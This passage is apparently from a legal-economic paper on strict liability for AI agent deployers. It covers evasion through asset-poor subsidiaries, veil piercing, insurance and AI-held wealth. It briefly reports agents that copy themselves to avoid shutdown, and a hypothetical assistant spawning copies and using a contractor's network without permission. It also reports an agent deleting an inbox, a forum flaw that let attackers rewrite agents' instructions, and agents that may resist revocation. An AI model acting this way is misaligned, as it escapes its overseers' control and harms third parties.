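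The court dismissed the claim against Carlton personally. It said that treating the ten companies as one business might let a victim collect from the other nine, but would not make a shareholder personally liable. To hold Carlton liable, Walkovszky had to show that Carlton was running the business as his own, for example by moving personal money in and out of the companies without regard to their separate existence. The court left it to the legislature to raise the insurance minimum if it was too low. Judge Keating dissented because he thought the owners had deliberately given the companies too little money to meet claims that any taxi business could expect.

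Walkovszky later rewrote his complaint to allege that Carlton had run the business as an individual, and the courts let that version go ahead. But the decision suggests that an owner who keeps separate accounts and follows corporate formalities can limit liability by dividing a dangerous business into small companies. Someone with ten AI agents could put each in its own company. Even if a court treated the companies as one business, the victim would gain only the other nine companies' small balances.

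The federal Superfund law of 1980 makes the owners and operators of toxic sites in the US pay for cleaning them up, without proof of fault. A cleanup costs $43 million on average, which may be more than a subsidiary has. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court considered when the parent company must pay as an operator. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) describes how federal appeals courts had disagreed on this question. Some held the parent liable if it had the power to control the subsidiary, and others only if it actually exercised control. The rest required veil piercing, in which a court disregards limited liability, usually because the owners have abused the company form.

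The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the two broader tests. A parent company is liable if a court pierces the corporate veil, or if it ran the polluting facility itself, for instance by having one of its own employees direct operations there. It isn't liable merely because it appointed the subsidiary's directors, monitored its performance, approved its budgets and set general policies.

A parent company could do all of that for a subsidiary that runs an AI agent. Sending one of its own treasury staff to check the agent's trades would be riskier, because that looks more like running the operation. The parent is therefore safest if it stays out of the agent's daily work, even if it has the best people to supervise the agent.

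*Bestfoods* concerned Superfund, a pollution statute, and wouldn't automatically apply to a new law on AI agents. But Superfund also imposes strict liability, and the Court found nothing in it that clearly displaced ordinary company law. If legislators made "the deployer" strictly liable and didn't mention parent companies, courts would probably conclude that ordinary company law still applied.

### Who is behind the company?

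Even a victim with a good argument for piercing the veil has to find out who controls the company. LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, argues that American governments often can't tell him. Most states sell companies whose owners can stay anonymous, and the states have no way of determining who controls them. Companies can incorporate in any state, and states compete for their fees. If one state regulates them strictly, they can move to another. LoPucki thinks this competition leads towards no meaningful regulation at all.

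His main concern is the extreme case of a company with no human controller, which an AI system could use to trade, build up wealth and commit crimes. (*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) similarly warns that legal personhood for AI could leave victims suing defendants with no assets.) But the same features of company law would also help a human backer who wants to stay hidden.

In 2021, after LoPucki wrote, Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act, which required most small companies to report their owners to the Treasury. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. Even a complete register would only partly answer LoPucki, because it would list the people who own a company without showing whether a person or an AI system makes its decisions.

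LoPucki's argument seems somewhat less powerful when applied to ownership, which matters more than control for strict deployer liability. Banks generally have to find out who is behind a company before they open an account, and a court can order a bank to hand over its records. An anonymous company therefore protects its owner well from a victim who can't afford a long lawsuit, but less well from one who has lost $5 million. *How to Count AIs* also replies to LoPucki that governments can impose conditions on access to markets and computing power, wherever a company is registered. Such conditions would work better against a company that needs American customers than against one that only needs a crypto wallet.

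### When nobody can find the deployer

Sometimes the victim doesn't have a company to sue. *How to Count AIs* calls the task of tying each action an AI system takes to a human principal the problem of thin identity. In its fictional example, set in 2030, a man lets an AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult models from other companies and an outside mapping service. Three months later the FBI arrives, because his network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. The records show that an agent calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved the route, but nobody admits to running it, and some of the other agents no longer exist.

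Even under strict deployer liability, the contractor would have to prove whose agent approved the route. A statute could help by making the man liable for every agent that his assistant created or hired, and for any agents those created or hired in turn. But if the unidentified Claude belonged to the mapping service, or to a criminal who had set a trap, the man might have to pay for harm caused by somebody else's agent.

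The rule could also make agents harder to trace. *How to Count AIs* points out that anyone who risks liability for AI agents would prefer, other things being equal, that nobody could connect the agents to him. Strict liability strengthens that motive even for careful deployers, because their precautions are no defence. Hiding is also easy, because starting another copy of a model takes far less effort than stealing a person's identity.

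Pearson (2026), in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, describes agents as "untethered" when there is no practical way to trace their actions to a person or institution that the law can hold responsible. This can happen in several ways:

- **Someone releases an agent on purpose.** Platforms already let people create agents that keep no logs, have no off switch, copy themselves when someone tries to stop them, and carry their own cryptocurrency.
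- **The deployer dies or disappears.** He may have fully intended to monitor the agent.
- **The deployer is out of reach.** A victim may know that the agent's owner is in North Korea and still have no way to make him pay.
- **The chain is too long.** One agent creates another, which creates a third, until nobody can connect the last one to the person who started the first.

Strict liability could do some good in the first case, before the agent is released. A person who expects to pay for everything a free agent later does has a strong reason not to release it, if he has assets and thinks someone could trace it to him. Once he has hidden his connection to it, the rule has no further effect. A foreign deployer is also less safe from liability if he keeps money or property in a country whose courts the victim can use.

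Pearson adds that the asset-poor intermediary could be a person instead of a company. An agent that can't open a bank account could pay someone to open one for it. Victims could sue that person, but he might own almost nothing. He would be liable for decisions he neither made nor understood, and he would have nobody to sue in turn.

As far as public figures show, untraceable agents don't yet control much money, since Hodge could attribute less than $2 million of x402 payments to AI agents of any kind. Pearson also argues that the holder of wealth outside the legal system can't easily buy property, enforce a contract or leave money safely with a bank. For somebody with $40 million to invest, a legal company with few assets is a much more convenient way to avoid liability than an anonymous wallet.

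### What chemical companies and shipowners did

In 1973 Allied Chemical handed over production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small firm that two of its former employees owned and ran. The firm bought its raw materials from Allied and sold the Kepone back to it. It discharged Kepone illegally into the James River in Virginia, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) fined it $3.8 million. By then the firm was worth $32, so it never paid, according to Alberini and Austin (1999) in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*.

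Allied didn't escape entirely, because it had also discharged Kepone illegally itself. In 1976 a federal court fined it more than $13 million, though the court later reduced the fine. Otherwise, the case resembles the management contract described above, with a rich company supplying the inputs and taking the output while a poor one does the dangerous work.

A more recent example comes from shipping, where the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 effectively removed the dollar limits on liability for spills in American waters. Van ’t Veld and colleagues report that Shell and Elf Aquitaine announced cuts in shipments to the United States on vessels they owned or managed. Refiners began refusing to take legal ownership of oil until it reached their plants. A Texas trader offered to own the oil during the voyage, and so bear the liability, for at least ten cents a barrel. Some shippers prepared to put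 each tanker in its own company. Single-ship companies owned 29.6% of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United States in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991.

Much of that increase probably came before the Act, so the figures don't show how much the Act caused. The trader's offer may be a better guide to what would happen with AI agents. If strict deployer liability became law, somebody could charge a fee to be the official deployer of other people's agents, and would need little more than a registered company and a willingness to go bankrupt. The customers would still have to persuade a court that they weren't deployers themselves.

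Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for this behaviour across many industries. They studied work that exposes people to substances that may make them ill years later. Because of the delay, a large firm can hand the work to a small one that may have closed before anyone falls ill. They found that the rate at which small corporations entered risky sectors changed substantially alongside changes in liability rules in the early 1970s. Greater exposure to liability tended to bring in more small firms.

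The study supports the general prediction that liability changes who does dangerous work. It is weaker evidence about AI agents, because a victim may notice a fraud or a break-in within days. A backer therefore couldn't rely on his intermediary closing before anyone sued, and would have to set it up with few assets from the start.

Alberini and Austin tested strict liability more directly by comparing American states from 1987 to 1995. Most states had passed their own versions of Superfund, and the number that imposed strict liability rose from 27 to 40 over the period. The others relied on negligence. For each state and year, the two economists counted the people hurt in chemical spills at industrial plants.

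States with a history of serious spills were more likely to adopt strict liability. After correcting for this, Alberini and Austin found that strict liability was associated with roughly half as many injuries. Without the correction, states with strict liability had more than twice as many injuries as similar states without it, and still about 40% more after allowing for permanent differences between states.

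They also found signs of evasion. In states with strict liability, a 1% increase in the number of manufacturing plants with fewer than 20 employees was associated with 1.24% more injuries, while the number of larger plants had no clear effect. In negligence states, injuries rose with the number of larger plants instead. This is consistent with strict liability leading large firms to pass dangerous work to small ones. A 2001 version of the study adds that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes without becoming more numerous.

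This is encouraging for supporters of strict deployer liability because it suggests that the rule can reduce harm even when some firms dodge it. Alberini and Austin's 2002 article reached the same overall conclusion for both the frequency and the severity of releases. But the result changed direction after a statistical correction, so it deserves some caution, and state totals can't show that any particular firm handed over its dangerous work. The study also measured firm size by number of employees because the economists had no data on assets. That would be a poor measure for AI companies, since a firm with no employees could control $40 million. Moving an agent to another company is also much easier than moving a chemical process, so evasion could be more common.

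Akey and Appel's 2021 *Journal of Finance* study of *Bestfoods* gives the clearest evidence on limited liability itself. The ruling gave parents new protection only in the parts of the country where appeals courts had used the broader tests, so Akey and Appel could compare plants there, about half of their sample, with plants where parents already had that protection. They used data from 1994 to 2003 on 6,953 parent companies, with an average of 2.8 plants each. They also compared plants with the same parent, and plants that used the same chemicals.

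Akey and Appel found that toxic ground pollution from the newly protected plants rose by 5% to 9% relative to the others in the five years after the ruling. Those plants also made 15% to 17% fewer pollution-reducing changes to their production processes, such as modifying equipment. The effects were concentrated among financially weaker subsidiaries, as Shavell's model predicts, because a parent's protection matters only when its subsidiary can't pay.

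But production and employment hardly changed, so protecting the parents made their subsidiaries less careful but no bigger. If AI agents followed the same pattern, closing the loophole would increase supervision but persuade few owners to take money away from their agents. Akey and Appel suggest that the costs of cleaning up and preventing ground pollution are often fixed, so they don't affect the cost of making one more product. The risk from an agent may depend more on how much it trades, in which case liability could have a larger effect on how much people delegate.

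The 5% to 9% figure also poorly predicts how much carelessness an AI intermediary would allow. These subsidiaries already existed, they owned plants they couldn't easily abandon, and the EPA regulated their waste under a separate law while they operated. An agent's company may have no plant and often no inspector.

A newer study of chemical companies found a much larger difference. Each extra layer in a corporate group was associated with 39% more toxic emissions, according to the Strategic Management Society's *New Study Suggests Major Chemical Corporations Hide Most Polluting Activities in Subsidiaries*. This doesn't show that adding a layer makes a plant dirtier, because companies may put the plants that were already dirtiest furthest from the parent. But an owner who does that to avoid penalties is using the same tactic.

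### Where the tactic stops working

People who do business with a company that has few assets can protect themselves. A bank that lends to a company worth $500,000 can ask the owner to guarantee the loan, and a timber merchant can ask for payment in advance. Either can also refuse to deal with the company's AI agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that banks have begun to block outside AI agents from their customers' accounts. Using a company without assets is therefore least useful against the parts of the rule that cover contracts and debts, at least when the sums are large enough for someone to check who is buying.

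A stranger whose computers the agent breaks into has no chance to ask for a guarantee. Strict deployer liability would change current law most in tort cases, which are also where a company with few assets can most easily defeat it.

A large firm has other reasons to hesitate. The manufacturer owns factories and stock, and has contracts with customers who expect it to stay in business. If its own staff instruct the agent and connect it to the firm's accounts, the firm is the deployer and all those assets are at risk. To avoid that, it would have to move its treasury work into a separate company and keep its own finance director at a distance from the agent that handles its cash. Many firms would rather pay $85,000 a year than manage $40 million that way. The manufacturer may also want to keep borrowing from the bank whose computers its agent might attack.

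Dividing a business into hundreds of companies is inconvenient too. Pearson recounts an example from *How to Count AIs* that AT&T hasn't created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers because that would disrupt its business. Pearson doubts that the inconvenience would deter an agent with no internal operations to disrupt. It might not deter the founder of a small trading firm either, if software can file the forms and keep the accounts for each company.

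The law also limits how much an owner can take out of a company. If he pays himself a large dividend when the company is already insolvent, or one that leaves it with unreasonably little money for its business, creditors may be able to recover the payment. But they have to find and sue him, and they can recover only money the company once had, so the law doesn't help them if the owner never funded the company properly.

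The tactic therefore suits a new venture better than an established manufacturer. The venture's founders might put $500,000 into a company, let an agent trade with the money, and take out the profits every quarter. They have no factory or existing customers to lose, and they may not think of the arrangement as evasion. Most people who start a small business use a company to limit what they can lose, so a court can't easily tell a founder who is avoiding liability for his agent from one who doesn't have much money.

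## Could insurance, minimum capital or owners' liability repair the rule?

The owner of the $500,000 company leaves his treasury agent unsupervised because he has too little to lose. Supervision saves him the equivalent of 1.5% of his stake each year, so he would need $4 million at stake to justify the supervisor's $60,000. The law could raise his stake by making him pay the company's debts himself, or by requiring the company to hold more money or buy insurance. It could also charge someone else who can pay, such as the model's developer.

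### Piercing the veil and undoing dividends

Courts can already make owners pay a company's debts in some cases, which is called piercing the corporate veil. Most American courts will do this only if the owner treated the company as an extension of himself and respecting its separate existence would allow a fraud or an injustice. Typical evidence is that he mixed its money with his own, kept no proper records, or gave it far too little capital for its business.

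Courts disagree about how much a company's lack of capital matters. In *Minton v. Cavaney* (1961), a girl drowned in a public pool run by a company with almost no assets. California's Supreme Court said that owners who put in too little capital and take an active part in the business can be personally liable. New York's highest court required the man hit by the taxi in *Walkovszky* to show more than that. English courts have been stricter still since *Prest v Petrodel* (2013), piercing the veil only when someone uses a company to escape an obligation he already has. A backer who forms his company before its agent harms anyone should therefore be safe.

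The law professor Robert Thompson studied about 1,600 American decisions in 1991 and found that courts had pierced the veil in about 40% of them, though never against the shareholders of a publicly traded company. Tort victims succeeded in 31% of their cases, and people with contract claims in 42%. This is odd, because tort victims have no chance to check the company's finances first. A larger study by Peter Oh in 2010 didn't find that tort victims did worse. Neither study shows how likely a typical victim is to win, since people with weak cases seldom sue.

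AI may make veil piercing harder. Courts have held many owners liable because of sloppy bookkeeping, but software can keep separate accounts and write minutes for a hundred companies at almost no cost. Victims would then have to rely mainly on the company's lack of capital, which some courts don't regard as enough.

Voidable transfer law lets creditors recover dividends that left a company with too little money, as well as any payment the company made to hinder or defraud them. Most American states have a version of the Uniform Voidable Transactions Act, which generally gives creditors four years to sue.

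Suppose the owner pays himself the $400,000 his agent earns each year as dividends. Even if a court reversed four years of those dividends, the victims could reach only $2.1 million, made up of $1.6 million in dividends and the $500,000 still in the company. With that much at stake, supervision is worth $31,500 a year to him, about half its cost.

### Ending limited liability for torts

Hansmann and Kraakman, in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), proposed a much bigger change, under which shareholders would owe whatever tort damages their company couldn't pay, in proportion to their holdings. Someone who owned a tenth of the $500,000 company would owe $450,000 after a $5 million accident. Limited liability would remain for contracts, because lenders can protect themselves.

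If the backer owns the whole company and has $5 million elsewhere, he now faces the same costs as the manufacturer and hires the supervisor. Lending the company money instead of investing it no longer helps him, because as owner he owes the victims whatever he collects first as lender. But he could hire an unrelated company to manage his money. Its shareholders would be liable and he wouldn't, so the job might go to a company whose shareholders have no other assets. Hansmann and Kraakman foresaw that such "high rollers" would take over some dangerous businesses. They suggested minimum capital for those industries, or liability for the firms that use them.

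They considered milder reforms and thought companies would dodge them. If parent companies were liable for wholly owned subsidiaries, a parent could avoid liability by selling 5% of a subsidiary's shares. One earlier proposal covered companies with up to 25 shareholders, and they expected many risky companies to avoid it by having 26.

The legal scholar Joseph Grundfest replied that investors would adapt. Shares in dangerous companies would end up with people whom American courts couldn't reach, or who held too little to be worth suing, while everyone else got similar returns through options and other securities. Janet Cooper Alexander argued that American procedural law would stop individual states from adopting the rule. In *Do the Capital Markets Compel Limited Liability* (1992), Hansmann and Kraakman answered that Congress could send all the claims to one court and make shareholders who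 resisted pay the costs of collection. They conceded that foreign shareholders were the hardest problem. They tentatively proposed requiring that, in risky industries, at least 60% of a company's shareholders be within reach of American courts, unless the company bought a lot of insurance.

Other critics doubt that the problem is large, because large companies rarely leave tort victims unpaid. Hansmann and Kraakman thought this record misleading, since victims who know a company can't pay in full often settle for less. They also pointed to Johns-Manville, an asbestos company whose reorganisation put $1.7 billion into a fund for victims. The fund ran out after settling 25,000 of more than 140,000 claims.

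Much of this debate concerns public companies with thousands of shareholders. The two founders of a small trading venture would be far easier to sue, provided that victims could find them. Unlimited liability therefore looks more practical for the companies most likely to use an AI agent to avoid liability to their victims than for large public companies.

LoPucki (2026), in *Against Limited Liability*, proposes holding the people who control a company liable, instead of all its shareholders. Victims could then usually bring one lawsuit rather than thousands. Owners anywhere would have to accept the authority of American courts if their company did business in the United States, and anyone who left a judgment unpaid could no longer do business there.

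LoPucki would base liability on the exercise of control, not the capacity to control. An owner who left everything to an AI agent could then argue that he had been able to control the company but never did, so supervising less would strengthen his defence. The statute would need to define control to include putting an agent in charge and leaving it alone.

### What happened when bank shareholders paid twice

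Shareholders of most American banks once had double liability. If the bank failed, they lost their investment and could owe up to the same amount again. Some states applied ordinary limited liability to the banks they regulated, so the two rules can be compared.

Aldunate and three colleagues compared state-regulated banks during the Great Depression that were similar in size and close together but had different liability rules (Aldunate 2021, *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure*). Banks with limited liability were 29% more likely to get into distress, 69% more likely to be taken over (a common fate for troubled banks) and 20% more likely to close permanently.

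Banks with double liability probably failed less often because their owners took fewer risks. The extra money can't be the reason, because it came in only after a bank had failed. Limited-liability banks didn't have more debt or less cash just before the Depression, but they may have made worse loans, or taken bigger risks once they started losing money. Depositors may also have trusted them less and withdrawn their money sooner.

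Aldunate cautions that bank managers in the 1920s usually owned a large part of their bank, which is less common today. That limits what the study implies for modern banks, but the founders of a small AI trading company would, much like those managers, own a large part of the business they run.

Shareholders' liability was easier to impose than to collect. *Shareholder Double Liability and Depositor Losses in Failed National Banks* (Tufts and Tufts, 2021) reports that between 1865 and 1935 the federal officials who wound up failed banks collected $95 million of the $181 million they demanded from shareholders, or 52%. The rate ranged from 16% in the District of Columbia to 85% in Delaware. Some insiders who expected trouble nominally sold their shares to associates who couldn't pay. Others held their shares through a company, but the officials could pursue that company's own shareholders.

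Double liability wouldn't solve the treasury problem. It would raise the small owner's stake from $500,000 to $1 million, which would make supervision worth $15,000 a year to him. The bank results suggest that a larger stake makes owners more careful, but his stake would have to grow eightfold before he hired the supervisor.

### Requiring more capital

A legislature could instead require companies to have a minimum amount of money before they deploy an unsupervised agent. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, works out when this helps. In his model, the requirement keeps out the people who would take the least care and are most likely to go ahead when the expected harm exceeds their gain, but it doesn't make anyone more careful.

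A minimum capital requirement also excludes some companies that should use agents. Suppose an agent is worth $150,000 a year more to a small company than an employee would be. Without supervision, it does $100,000 of expected harm, so society would gain $50,000, but the company can't use the agent because it lacks the required capital. For this reason, Shavell finds that the best requirement is always lower than the harm. A company that could pay almost all of the damages behaves almost as well as one that could pay everything, so excluding it would do little good.

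In the treasury example, a capital requirement of $4 million would make every company that used an agent supervise it. A company with $500,000 would have to raise another $3.5 million. If its owner paid 10% a year for that money and earned 4% by leaving it on deposit, the difference would cost $210,000 a year, more than twice the expected harm from an unsupervised agent. Many small companies would go without an agent rather than raise the money.

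That might be welcome to someone worried about AI-held wealth. But a badly drafted requirement could increase that wealth, because the company might give the extra $3.5 million to its agent, which might then lose it before any victim could claim it. The capital would have to stay with a bank or trustee, where the agent could not spend it.

Hansmann and Kraakman mainly objected that regulators can't choose a sensible figure. An amount that suits an agent trading bonds would be far too high for one that books meeting rooms. Regulators might then choose a figure low enough for the safest companies, or leave it unchanged while the possible harm grew. New York's $10,000 insurance minimum for taxis similarly covered only a small part of the damage from a serious accident.

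### Making the company buy insurance

Shavell generally prefers insurance if insurers can see how careful their customers are. Suppose the law requires each deployer to have $5 million in assets and insurance combined. The $500,000 company needs a policy of roughly $4.5 million. If the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out, the owner's yearly costs are:

| | Premium | Expected loss of the company's own money | Supervisor | Total |
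|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No supervision** | $92,000 | $8,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| **Supervision that the insurer can see** | $23,000 | $2,000 | $60,000 | $85,000 |
| **Supervision that the insurer can't see** | $92,000 | $2,000 | $60,000 | $154,000 |

If the insurer can check that somebody reviews the agent's decisions, the owner hires a supervisor, because the premium falls by more than the supervisor costs. His cost is then $85,000, the same as the rich manufacturer's, and he doesn't have to raise $3.5 million.

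If the insurer can't check whether anyone reviews them, it has to assume that nobody does and charge $92,000 either way. Hiring a supervisor would then make no financial sense for the owner. He has slightly less reason to take care than he would without insurance, because the premium leaves only $408,000 in the company to lose. Cutting the risk is now worth about $6,100 to him, down from $7,500.

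The effect on a richer company could be much worse. Shavell's rule lets the manufacturer go without insurance because it can pay $5 million itself. If the law made it buy a full policy, and the premium didn't depend on supervision, the insurer would bear the whole loss and the manufacturer would dismiss its supervisor. Shavell notes that the law sometimes bans insurance instead, for instance against criminal fines. A ban could make risk-averse deployers more careful.

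Compulsory insurance would affect whether a company uses an agent, even if the insurer can't see how the company supervises it. Without insurance, the small company replaced its employee with an agent worth only $70,000 a year more. With compulsory insurance, the agent would cost the company $100,000 a year in premiums and expected losses, so it would keep the employee. If the agent earned an extra $400,000, the company would still use it.

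These figures leave out the insurer's costs. Assessing a small company's risk might cost more than the expected harm, and some worthwhile agents would then go unused.

### When supervision limits the damage

In these examples, a supervisor makes an accident less likely. A supervisor can also reduce the harm an accident does, for example by noticing a break-in and switching the agent off. Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, show that a poor company has even less reason to supervise when supervision reduces the harm rather than the likelihood of an accident.

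Suppose the chance of an accident is always 2%, but a supervisor reduces the harm from $5 million to $1.25 million. Expected harm falls from $100,000 to $25,000, as before. To the owner of a $500,000 company, though, the two accidents are equally bad, because either one takes everything the company has. He wouldn't even pay for the $5,000 AI monitor if it only limited the damage.

Kim and Koh find that care in this situation is all or nothing. If the best level of care costs *x\** and leaves a harm of *h(x\*)*, and the accident has a chance *p* of happening, a company takes that care only if its assets are at least

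*h(x\*) + x\*/p*

Here that is $1.25 million plus $60,000 divided by 0.02, or $4.25 million. A company with less than this takes no care at all.

A regulator could easily set the capital requirement too low. If it studied well-run companies, it would see accidents that did $1.25 million of harm and might think that much capital was enough. But companies with only $1.25 million wouldn't supervise their agents, and their accidents would do $5 million of harm. Kim and Koh conclude that the right requirement can exceed the harm that a careful company would do, whereas Shavell's requirement is always below the harm. If careless companies do enough damage, the best policy may be to exclude all of them.

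### Texas oil wells

Texas tried something similar with a 2001 law that made oil and gas producers buy private cover for environmental damage they couldn't pay for themselves. Insurers based the price on each producer's finances and safety record, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). Small producers' violations of water-protection rules then fell noticeably, while large producers' violations hardly changed.

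Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, finds that small firms also produced less, and that most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. An earlier version of his study estimated that about 5% of producers, including those with the worst records, left the industry almost immediately. Among those that stayed, the smallest 80% cut their oil production by about 4% on average.

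This is the best evidence that compulsory cover can work on companies with few assets. The Texas requirement changed how carefully companies worked and how much work they did, whereas the ruling that Akey and Appel studied mainly affected care. If deployers of AI agents responded as the Texas companies did, some careless deployers would give up their agents entirely.

It didn't end the problem of producers leaving others to clean up. By May 2026, the estimated bill for plugging and cleaning up abandoned wells in Texas had reached a record $202 million (Cowan 2026, *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars*). There were more of these wells, they were deeper, and the work cost more.

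Insurers also know far more about oil wells than about AI agents. A well stays in one place, and plugging it typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, according to the NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. Nobody can give a comparable range for the damage an AI agent might cause, for example by breaking into a bank.

### What insurers were offering by 2026

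Some insurers have begun to cover losses caused by AI, while others are moving to exclude them. Since April 2025 the start-up Armilla has sold cover through Lloyd's of London for losses when AI systems malfunction. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. Some insurers, including W. R. Berkley, drafted broader exclusions.

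Douglas's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue* cites a report that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI risks is still "silent", meaning that it comes from policies that don't mention AI. Lior, who also advises an insurer, told Douglas that insurers could adapt their existing policies instead of broadly excluding AI, but that they might not act until there was a major loss.

Silent cover is a problem for strict deployer liability even when the deployer is rich. If the manufacturer's ordinary policy covers its treasury agent without mentioning it, the premium probably doesn't depend on whether anyone supervises the agent. The manufacturer could then dismiss the supervisor and let its insurer pay for the accidents, apart from any excess on the policy. Excluding AI agents from ordinary policies would return the loss to the manufacturer and restore its reason to supervise, but it would also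 leave victims of poor companies with nothing.

In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, the actuary James Li explains why the risk is hard to price. An agent may act differently when given the same task again, and its records often don't show why it acted. He gives the example of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that deleted the inbox of a director at Meta's AI laboratory. An insurer that can't establish how an accident happened will struggle to reward customers who took more care.

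Insurers also rely on accidents happening independently, but many AI agents may fail at the same time. Li describes a security flaw in Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, that let outsiders change the posts agents were reading. An attacker could have altered the instructions of thousands of agents at once. An insurer with 10,000 customers using the same model might go years without a claim and then receive thousands in a week.

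An insurer can solve part of this problem by requiring the precautions itself. It could refuse to cover payments above $50,000 unless a named person approved them, and ask the bank for proof. To check that this person reads payments before approving them, it could occasionally add a fake one to the queue.

If insurers refused to cover unsupervised agents at any price, compulsory insurance would in effect ban them at every company that couldn't pay $5 million itself. That would be a strong barrier to AI-held wealth among small companies, but not among the large ones, which have most of the money.

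### Charging the firms behind the agent

The law could also make another company pay whatever the deployer can't. Hansmann and Kraakman describe how Superfund did this for toxic waste. Courts interpreted it as making parent companies liable, along with some customers and lenders. An earlier law had required waste firms to have minimum assets or insurance. The industry changed from many tiny companies to fewer, larger and better-funded ones, though Hansmann and Kraakman couldn't separate the effects of the two laws. *Bestfoods* later narrowed the liability of parent companies.

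Suppose the developer of the treasury agent's model had to pay the $4.5 million that the small company couldn't. The developer would expect to pay $90,000 a year if nobody supervised the agent and $22,500 if somebody did, and could charge the company accordingly. The owner would save $67,500 in fees by hiring the $60,000 supervisor. The developer would in effect be an insurer, but one that could see much of what the agent did and could change the product so that large payments always needed a person's approval.

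Shavell points out that this works well only if the company that pays can observe how much care is taken. A cloud company may not know what its customers' agents are doing. It would then have to charge everyone the same higher price, so careful customers would subsidise careless ones. Shavell also notes that firms facing this kind of liability may reduce their own capital, so a developer might start selling access through a small subsidiary.

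Banks and payment firms could play a narrower role. They already verify customers' identities, and a statute could require them to record a deployer for every agent that uses an account, along with proof of the deployer's insurance. A bank that skipped the check would have to compensate the victims itself. This duty would help with agents that nobody can trace, and banks would be able to carry it out. The US Commerce Department proposed a similar duty for cloud companies in January 2024, though only to identify foreign customers.

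Identity checks wouldn't expose an owner who had given an agent his log-in, because the payments would look like his own. The bank would need to detect automated use, or offer agents a separate kind of log-in and bar them from using the ordinary one.

All of this is weaker against an open-weight model, which anyone can download, alter and run on their own computers. An agent's software can run at home and still send each request to a model on the developer's servers. But if the model runs at home too, the developer can't see what the agent does, charge more for risky uses or switch it off, and no cloud company is involved either. Lior told Douglas that open-weight models also make it harder to prove what caused the harm.

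A legislature could make a model's developer liable for whatever people do with it after its release. But developers could hardly insure against uses they can't observe, so many would stop releasing models. The models already in circulation would remain, and a developer in another country might ignore the law.

Someone with a private model and $40 million to invest will probably want a bank or a broker, and either could ask for a named deployer and proof of insurance. An agent that earns stablecoins and spends them on computing power may never deal with a bank or a broker. The issuers of the largest stablecoins can freeze them, but they usually don't know who holds a wallet until the holder exchanges the coins for ordinary money.

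## Would less wealth be AI-held, or would only its legal form change?

If the repairs ensured that every deployer could pay and every victim could find the responsible deployer, victims would be compensated and deployers would take sensible care. But wealth could still keep passing into AI systems' control.

### Growing rich without hurting anyone

The main objection to the rule as a barrier runs as follows:

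1. Strict deployer liability costs a deployer money only when his agent harms someone, breaks a contract or leaves a debt for him to pay.
2. A competent agent can gain control of a great deal of wealth while rarely doing any of these things.
3. So the rule barely affects AI systems that gain wealth lawfully and competently.

The first step describes the rule. The second is a claim about business, and it is plausible for investment, because an agent that buys and holds shares and government bonds gives nobody a reason to sue. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) finds no technical obstacle to letting an AI system trade shares without human confirmation, using bank accounts it controls.

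Suppose an agent manages $10 million, earns 8% a year and reinvests all its earnings. After ten years it manages about $21.6 million. If the deployer's liability costs 0.1% of the assets each year and is paid out of the fund, the fund still reaches about $21.4 million. The unsupervised treasury agent cost the manufacturer $100,000 a year on $40 million, or 0.25%. At that rate the fund reaches about $21.1 million.

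The deployer will also compare the agent with a human manager. If the human would earn 7%, the fund would reach only $19.7 million, so the deployer keeps the agent. A liability cost of 0.1% would make him switch to the human only if the agent's advantage is smaller than 0.1 percentage points. Even then he may keep the agent, because he might also have to pay for harm that a human manager caused.

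The rule therefore does most to keep money away from clumsy agents, but people who worry about AI-held wealth worry mainly about capable ones. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* discusses whether superintelligent systems could together hold enough assets to influence markets or politics, or to withhold resources from people. An agent that bought up farmland and refused to sell any might hurt a lot of people, but refusing to sell is not normally a tort.

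### Rare disasters and cautious lenders

An average cost of $10,000 a year, or 0.1% of the $10 million fund, could come from a 0.02% chance each year of a $50 million judgment. Suppose the fund's owner has $60 million in total, enough to pay it. Economists often assume that losing half of one's wealth is equally bad however much one starts with. He would then pay about $21,500 a year to eliminate the risk, roughly twice its average cost. That is still only about 0.2% of the fund, so he would keep the agent.

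This reply to the objection is stronger if nobody knows the odds. If the annual chance of the $50 million judgment were 2%, the expected cost would be $1 million a year, more than the $800,000 that the agent earns. An owner who can't tell a 2% risk from a 0.02% risk might reasonably keep his money away from the agent, and an insurer who can't tell either might refuse coverage. This could be the rule's largest effect on AI-held wealth while agents are new, but it would probably fade as deployers and insurers gained experience, unless agents changed too fast for past experience to be useful.

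Lenders might insist on human involvement for longer than owners would. A bank that has lent to the manufacturer doesn't share the extra profit when the treasury agent does well, but it stands to lose if a large judgment leaves the firm short of money. It could make human approval of large transactions a condition of the loan, even if the owner would prefer not to require it.

### The right to take the money back

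Supporters can also argue that the rule keeps a named person responsible for every fund. Kolt explains that a principal can end an agent's role by revoking its authority. The manufacturer's director could cancel the treasury agent's log-ins, and a firm that pays for the agent's mistakes has a reason to make sure he still can. If AI systems owned assets outright, there might be no one with the right to revoke their authority.

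This matters a good deal if the fear is that an agent will suddenly start misusing money, but less if the agent keeps doing well, because the owner then has no wish to stop it. Kolt adds that ending an agent's role may be disruptive where a lot depends on it, and impractical if the agent can resist. *How to Count AIs* considers companies that people own and AI systems run. An owner who disliked how such a company used its money could pay everything out to himself and close it. But if the company did well, he might rationally let the AI systems spend some of its money on goals of their own.

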